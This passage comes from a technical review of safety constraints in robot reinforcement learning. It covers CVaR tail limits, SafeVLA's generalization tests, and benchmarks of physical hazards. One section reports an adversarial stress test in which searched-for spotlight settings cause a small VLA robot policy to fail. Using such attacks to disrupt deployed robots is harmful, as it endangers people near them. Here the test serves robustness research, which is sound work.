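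A robot can give up on its task and still have such a bad tail, which is odd because a robot that stayed in a safe starting position would presumably have no cost at all. A tail-safe policy should therefore exist, but the methods failed to find it. The worst episodes built up their cost over long stretches, which suggests that the robot stayed in or near a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which makes it hard to penalise only the dangerous actions, but they say their results don't isolate the cause. Each configuration also had only one training run.

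The results were very different in locomotion, where a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers tested their own method, OQ-SAC, which fixes the penalty weight for each task and penalises the predicted average of the worst quarter of outcomes. While gathering experience, it also favours actions that might turn out better than it currently estimates. Its policies were tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. On the HalfCheetah task, the worst tenth of outcomes had a cost of zero, compared with 597 for SAC-Lagrangian. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian methods in the comparison produced a tail-safe result.

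But special tail methods weren't necessary for locomotion. When the researchers made OQ-SAC penalise average cost instead, it remained tail-safe on both tasks they checked and earned a higher return on one of them with equal training. In single runs, SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe when they trained it with an average limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25. Lowering the average limit is the simplest option for SafeVLA too, and its success fell modestly under a stricter limit.

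Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and successful. Under OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within the limit, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were safe.

This explanation comes close to restating what it explains. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average no more than the limit of 25, at least one of those ten must be within the limit, and so must the other 90. Most episodes of a tail-safe policy must therefore be safe, and if the policy also has a good return, most of those safe episodes will usually be successful. The measure is still a useful diagnostic because an engineer can check it before tightening a constraint. By this measure, SafeVLA's object-finding policy, with 86.5% success and fewer than two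 violations per episode, looks more promising than the navigation policies in the study. Its fetching policy, with about eight violations per episode, looks less promising.

The researchers also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using OQ-SAC:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
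| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The average for the worst tenth of episodes mostly rose with the number of hazards, and it exceeded the limit even with one hazard. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were safe, but the worst tenth still averaged 116 because the few unsafe episodes were so severe. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exception to the trend may be due to chance.

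Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of task type from other possible causes, since every task with a controllable tail was locomotion and every task without one was navigation. Most results come from three training runs, and each CVaR figure uses ten episodes per run. The policies received short lists of numbers instead of camera images and had one cost limit. The study therefore shows that a bad tail can persist under much stricter training, but not that it would in SafeVLA's houses.

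### Lower training cost and catastrophic episodes

Tetteh and Fleming's other study, from September 2026, shows why engineers should measure extreme failures after training. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to add a small bonus to the reward when an image of the scene resembled written descriptions of good driving. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit.

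In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. After two million training steps, the average cost in the training log was 25.6 with the bonus and 43.0 without it. When the finished policies were tested, the catastrophe rate was 11.3% with the bonus and 12.5% without it. Over all six runs of each method, including shorter ones, the rate was half a percentage point lower with the bonus, with a 95% interval from 3.1 points lower to 1.9 points higher.

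The average test costs also barely differed (about 32 and 34), so this isn't a clear case of a better average hiding an unchanged tail. The large difference appeared only in the training log. During training, the policy picks its actions partly at random, whereas in the tests it always takes its most probable action.

On the hardest setting of a driving simulator, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. On the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

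### Methods that constrain the tail directly

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, report better results with a CVaR constraint. Their method, VIA, trains a small wheeled robot to cross an arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, using distance readings from a laser scanner. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle costs 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. VIA relies on another way to write CVaR:

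$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_u \Big\{ u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - u)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $u$ is the cost at which the worst fraction of episodes begins. Training estimates it continually, raising $u$ when more than 10% of recent episodes reach it and lowering $u$ when fewer do. The policy also receives $u$ as a budget that shrinks as costs occur, so it can distinguish a careful episode from one already going badly. A critic predicts the range of future costs, and the policy's penalty depends on the part of that range above the remaining budget.

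VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of simulated trials and collided in 1.7%. The best method with a limit on average cost, RCPO, had 90.0% success and 4.0% collisions, even though its average cost was lower (1.17, compared with 1.52). Two other CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24% of trials, so a tail constraint alone doesn't explain VIA's result. A more direct test changed only the size of the tail within VIA:

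| Fraction of episodes in the constraint | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 86.0% | 12.0% |
| Worst 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst 10% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Focusing on a smaller tail improved both safety and success, perhaps because a collision ends the episode before the robot can succeed. In 500 trials with a real robot, VIA succeeded 90.0% of the time and collided 8.0% of the time.

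These results seem to conflict with the navigation failures that Tetteh and Fleming reported, but the tasks differ. VIA's episodes last at most 300 steps and end at the first collision, so a robot can't accumulate a huge cost by staying in contact with an obstacle. The simulated tests used only ten fixed start-goal pairs, and He and colleagues measured collisions and average cost rather than the finished policy's CVaR.

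VIA also adjusts its multiplier using a rougher quantity than CVaR. The multiplier rises when $u$ plus the average cost exceeds the limit, which is 10 in VIA. Suppose 8 of 100 episodes have a cost of 100 and the others have a cost of 0. Then $u$ is about 0 and the sum is about 8, so the multiplier would fall even though the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 80.

Keswani and colleagues avoid this by calculating CVaR from the actual costs of recent episodes:

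$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{recent episodes}] - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. This is SafeVLA's multiplier rule with the tail in place of the average. In the example with ten episodes at a cost of 100, the excess over a limit of 25 would be 75 instead of −15, so the multiplier would rise sharply. Their full method, SL-SAC, had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with reductions of 19% to 63% on the speed-limit tasks. But those figures are average costs, so they don't show how much the tail improved.

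Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit. Estimating that probability directly is hard when it should be small, because most batches contain few such episodes or none, and CVaR estimates have the same weakness. Their method, Canary, instead uses the average cost $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which depend on every episode in the batch. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of exceeding a limit $\ell$ is at most $\varepsilon$ if

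$$\mu + \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; \ell.$$

For a probability of 10%, the square root is 3, so the average plus three standard deviations must stay within the limit. In the example with ten costly episodes, $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 30, so the sum is 100, which exceeds a limit of 25.

The condition holds for any distribution of costs with that average and spread, so it is stricter than necessary for most of them and rules out some policies that are safe enough. Tangri and Calliess report that Canary was the only method that reliably kept the probability within its limit during training in all three test environments.

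Zhang and colleagues plan to try CVaR in future work, along with estimates of the policy's uncertainty that could make the robot more cautious when it is unsure. Their current batches are too small for CVaR, since each holds only about seven full-length episodes and the worst tenth of that is less than one episode. They would have to use much larger batches or combine costs from many batches, as Keswani and colleagues do. If they combined batches, the multiplier would depend partly on accidents caused by older versions of the policy.

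## Risks and settings that were not in training

A limit on the worst episodes, like a limit on the average, covers only the kinds of episode that occur in training. A household robot will also meet unfamiliar rooms, oddly worded instructions and accidents that nobody put on the list. If a share $q$ of its errands takes place in such new settings, its average cost is

$$J_C = (1-q)\,J_{\text{familiar}} + q\,J_{\text{new}},$$

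and training limits only $J_{\text{familiar}}$. SafeVLA's average cost for finding an object is 1.854, and the limit is 2.32. If a tenth of errands were in new settings, the cost there could reach about 6.5 before the overall average exceeded the limit. If every errand were, it could reach only 2.32.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently.

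Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeVLA's safe behaviour shows "robust generalization". They tested this by changing the list of risks, the scenes, the appearance of the rooms and the instructions.

### Five new predicates from GPT-4

To find risks outside their own list, Zhang and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to analyse unsafe behaviour in recorded episodes. From its suggestions they chose five new safety predicates: misuse of electrical appliances, pointless movement such as spinning on the spot, getting stuck in or hitting doorways, making any object fall, and hitting a wall. They then counted violations of these predicates without retraining the policies. The last column of the table gives coverage, the share of each new kind of violation that the original five predicates also flagged.

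| Violations per episode | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 0.436 | 0.351 | 0.015 | 99.50% |
| Movement | 4.328 | 5.362 | 0.240 | 95.29% |
| Doors | 1.667 | 1.548 | 0.065 | 99.21% |
| Fallen objects | 1.333 | 0.679 | 0.185 | 96.66% |
| Walls | 1.910 | 0.210 | 0.025 | 100% |
| Total for the new five | 9.647 | 11.140 | 0.530 | |
| Total for the original five | 13.503 | 13.020 | 1.920 | |

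SafeVLA's total is 95% lower than FLaRe's. FLaRe's five entries add up to only 8.150, so its printed total may be wrong, but with that sum the reduction would still be 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned a general safety logic rather than just memorising five constraints.

The coverage figures weaken that conclusion, because training had already penalised nearly all of these violations under other names. For instance, a robot that hit a door frame in a narrow gap incurred a corner cost. If the coverage figures apply to FLaRe's counts, only about 0.29 of its 8.15 new violations per episode were outside the original list. A policy that eliminated every violation on the original list and left the rest unchanged would then have about 0.29 new violations per episode, fewer than SafeVLA's 0.53. SafeVLA's result is therefore possible without any transfer to new kinds of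 risk.

High coverage does support a different claim by Zhang and colleagues, that their original list represents the common accidents in these houses well. But the new predicates become a weaker test of transfer as the original list covers them better. A stronger test would count only the violations that the original predicates miss.

The overlap may come from the kind of data GPT-4 received. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave it accident logs, each listing the objects in view, the robot's action and a collision message. If the new predicates came from similar logs, most would describe collisions that the simulator had already recorded. That would explain why "movement", which is meant to include harmless spinning, overlaps so much with tests that require a collision, a contact or a disturbed object.

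### New scenes and obstacle positions

DivScene, a dataset with 81 scene types, provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues grouped its scenes into six categories and ran the policies in them without further training. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost.

| Scenes | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.20 / 15.4 | 0.33 / 15.1 | 0.42 / 2.3 |
| Home | 0.39 / 9.6 | 0.50 / 11.0 | 0.51 / 0.5 |
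| Leisure | 0.29 / 17.1 | 0.32 / 12.5 | 0.35 / 1.5 |
| Working | 0.21 / 16.7 | 0.30 / 7.8 | 0.30 / 0.6 |
| Public | 0.27 / 17.4 | 0.35 / 10.1 | 0.35 / 0.9 |
| Safety-critical | 0.23 / 11.9 | 0.32 / 3.5 | 0.32 / 0.4 |
| Average | 0.28 / 14.4 | 0.37 / 10.5 | 0.39 / 1.0 |

SafeVLA succeeded at least as often as FLaRe in every category, at about a tenth of the safety cost. Inactivity can't explain much of the difference in cost, because a robot that mostly stood still could not have matched FLaRe's success rate. The hazards were still the original five, so the test shows only that the policy avoids familiar kinds of accident in unfamiliar places. The "safety-critical" label refers to the type of place, such as a hospital or kitchen, and not to how often robots hit things there, since FLaRe's cost was lowest in that category.

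*SafeDojo* independently tested SafeVLA's method with a robot arm. The researchers trained policies with an obstacle close to the target, then tested them with the obstacle farther away but in the arm's path. SafeVLA's method had a safe success rate of 49.5%, compared with 43.4% for imitation alone. This 6-point gain was as large as with the obstacle in its training position. SafeDojo's own method, which had led SafeVLA's by 8 points in the training positions, was only 0.1 points ahead in the new ones. On the longest tasks, SafeVLA's method had a safe success rate of 19%, compared with 24% for imitation.

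### New colours, lighting and materials

Zhang and colleagues also changed how the simulated houses looked. They randomised the colours of walls, floors, ceilings, doors and windows, the brightness and tint of the light, and the materials of objects. The table gives the success rate and average cost for SafeVLA, with the cost limits in the last row.

| Change | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
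| None | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.984 |
| Colour | 0.804 / 3.095 | 0.902 / 1.816 | 0.602 / 15.337 |
| Lighting | 0.833 / 2.490 | 0.928 / 0.687 | 0.605 / 8.516 |
| Materials | 0.839 / 2.983 | 0.916 / 0.638 | 0.653 / 8.244 |
| All three | 0.817 / 3.212 | 0.903 / 0.406 | 0.589 / 12.496 |
| Cost limit | 2.32 | 1.42 | 8.67 |

Success fell by only 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the average safety cost rose by 59% for finding an object, more than doubled for picking one up, and rose by 24% for fetching. All four changes pushed the cost of finding an object above the limit enforced in training. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the safety costs as contained and highly stable. The costs are still far below FLaRe's in unchanged houses, but Zhang and colleagues don't report FLaRe's costs under the same changes, so how the changes affect SafeVLA's advantage is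 unknown.

*ShieldVLA* repeats the comparison using a retrained SafeVLA and its own method, which switches during training between pursuing reward and recovering safety. On navigation, colour and lighting changes raised SafeVLA's average cost from 1.82 to 3.01 and lowered ShieldVLA's from 1.44 to 0.95. ShieldVLA's success rate stayed between 0.64 and 0.70, so its cost did not fall simply because the robot had stopped. On fetching, both costs rose, SafeVLA's by 3.05 and ShieldVLA's by 1.07.

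The paper's explanation is that SafeVLA's single multiplier is tuned to the costs seen in training and cannot adjust afterwards, while ShieldVLA's safety critic gives more pessimistic estimates when images look unfamiliar, which triggers recovery earlier. The point about the multiplier is correct, but the claim about the critic conflicts with the paper's description of the method, in which the critic controls which training signal the policy receives and the finished policy runs without it. Neither robot has a multiplier or a switch at test time, so the difference must come from what each policy learned. For example, ShieldVLA's policy may have learned to stay farther from obstacles, which would leave more room for errors in perception.

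### Reworded and garbled instructions

In another test, Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction or distorted the camera image while the robot looked for an object.

| Change | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 1.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.749 | 2.510 |
| Different sentence structure | 0.829 | 3.960 |
| Garbled text | 0.296 | 2.547 |
| Changed order | 0.195 | 1.285 |
| Flipped image | 0.628 | 3.540 |
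| Image noise | 0.820 | 2.640 |

FLaRe handled synonyms much worse. Its success rate fell from 0.822 to 0.570, and its cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA does not become unsafe even when a confusing instruction makes it fail.

The low costs could reflect caution or inactivity, depending on what the robot does when it fails. Zhang and colleagues observed that on impossible tasks it often stops moving after a while, and it may do the same when it doesn't understand an instruction. As a rough estimate, if successful episodes had the usual average cost of 1.85, failed episodes with the changed order would average about 1.15, which fits a robot that explores a little and stops. Failed episodes with garbled text would average about 2.8, so the robot must have kept moving in many of them.

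Episodes in which the robot stops don't show whether it can work safely while confused. The sentence-structure test is more informative. Success hardly changed but the safety cost still doubled, so the robot was evidently active and less careful.

The costs also omit a danger that arises when the robot misunderstands an instruction. If someone asks for a cup and the robot carefully brings a knife, it may violate none of the five predicates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply uniformly, whatever the instruction.

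### Robust to lighting, blind to colour

A robot can score well under changed lighting even when it has lost information it needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) demonstrated this in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* by searching for the spotlight colour, brightness, height and width that most disrupted a robot controlled by SmolVLA, a small VLA. In simulation, the worst spotlight reduced success rates on three groups of tasks from 58–89% to zero and moved the arm up to 115 cm off its normal path.

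The usual remedy is to train on images with randomly altered colours. Watanabe and colleagues shifted hue over its whole range and also varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The resulting policy kept nearly all its success under the worst spotlight. They then tested both policies on greyscale images and found that the colour-trained policy had become robust by ignoring colour. It did about as well as before (90.5% compared with 89.8% on one group of tasks), while the original policy's success rate fell to between 0% and 10%.

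Most simulated tasks don't penalise this, because their objects differ in shape. In a test on a real arm, the researchers placed a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape on the table and told the robot which to pick up. Each policy had 80 trials in each lighting condition.

| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colour properties varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
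| Hue kept fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The colour training is written as a min-max problem over image changes, but it approximates the maximum with random sampling because finding the worst change for every image would take too long. In normal light, the policy trained on altered hues picked up the wrong ball in 90% of its failures. Keeping hue fixed while varying everything else solved the problem for SmolVLA. It helped less with the larger model $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded only 47.5% of the time in normal light before any colour training and 51.3% with hue fixed.

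The study measured task success, not safety, but colour can also signal danger, as with a glowing burner or a red warning light. A policy that did not use colour would probably do well in tests that repaint the walls. SafeVLA's cost rose when the colours changed, which suggests that its policy still uses them. ShieldVLA's navigation cost fell, and a greyscale test could show whether its policy has stopped using colour.

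### From simulation to a real robot

The direct evidence that SafeVLA works outside simulation is one demonstration. Zhang and colleagues ran a trained policy on a pick-up task, using a robot with two arms, humanlike hands and a camera. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They published videos but do not give the number of trials, the success rate or the violation rate.

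The policy's input also differed from that in the main experiments. Separate pretrained models estimated each object's position and orientation from the camera images, and the policy worked from those estimates. This avoids much of the visual difference between simulation and reality. The researchers also adjusted the simulator to match the real robot's movements and had the policy issue high-level movement commands, leaving motor control to other software. These choices are reasonable, but the demonstration doesn't test whether a policy that learned safety from simulated images stays safe with real ones. It also doesn't test driving through a home, where corners and blind spots account for most of the simulated cost.

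Zhang and colleagues say the demonstration validates the transfer of safety constraints to the physical world. They don't report violation rates, so it shows only that transfer is possible in at least one setting. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they name reliance on simulation as a primary weakness and call extensive tests on physical robots a necessary next step.

SafeDojo's trials on a real arm give SafeVLA's method stronger support. The method completed 18 of 50 trials safely, compared with 5 for the policy trained only by imitation. The real demonstrations contained no collisions, so the policies could learn about unsafe contact only from simulation. The trials covered five tabletop tasks and one kind of hazard, a box in the arm's path.

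*VLA-Stem* (2026) reports collision rates for a separate safety policy that works alongside a VLA. The researchers trained the safety policy only in simulation, then used it on a real arm for stowing and stacking objects. As in Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, the policy received obstacle positions instead of raw images. These positions came from printed markers and an extra camera. Collisions fell from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, and success rose from at most 20% to 47–60%. Each condition had 15 trials, so the lowest collision rate represents three collisions.

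### Heat, force and other hazards outside the list

None of these tests adds a new kind of physical danger. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines 13 categories of risk for VLAs. Five are physical, four concern instructions (such as unsafe or contradictory commands), and four concern vision (such as a hidden hazard or a misleading patch in the image). The benchmark has 66 simulated tabletop scenarios for the physical hazards, and the researchers vary the instructions and images in these scenarios.

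Each physical hazard has a safety margin. For heat, the margin is the distance to the hot region minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, but a small positive margin also adds to the cost. SafeVLA's test for dangerous equipment instead requires contact and a change in the object's state, so an arm that passed just above a lit burner would add no cost. Lyu and colleagues describe an episode in which a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 40% of the time too close to a heat source, without crossing the hard limit.

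The table gives the safe success rate and normalised cost for the strongest and weakest of the four policies with full results. The costs aren't comparable with SafeVLA's violation counts.

| Hazard | OpenVLA-OFT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive force or torque | 0.46 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.40 |
| Heat and energy | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.54 |
| Too close to an obstacle, edge or forbidden area | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.16 / 0.47 |
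| Two robot arms too close together | 0.44 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.34 |
| Actions in the wrong order | 0.47 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.29 |

Heat and energy hazards were the hardest for both policies. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the precise spatial judgement they require. SafeVLA's list overlaps with the third row because it penalises some collisions, but it has no test for the amount of force, nearness to heat, distance between two arms or order of actions.

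The weaker policies' failures were more likely to include a violation. More than half of ACT's did, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's. Lyu and colleagues conclude that better perception and control make robots safer. Among Fan and colleagues' kitchen policies, however, the share of episodes without a violation barely changed with success, so the relationship between success and safety seems to depend on the tasks and the rules.

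Changes to the scene or camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording did. As the images got worse, the safety cost rose before success collapsed, much as SafeVLA's did when colours changed. Lyu and colleagues did not test SafeVLA, and it is unclear whether its training would help with heat or force. Neither their physical hazards nor SafeVLA's five hazards include contact with a person.
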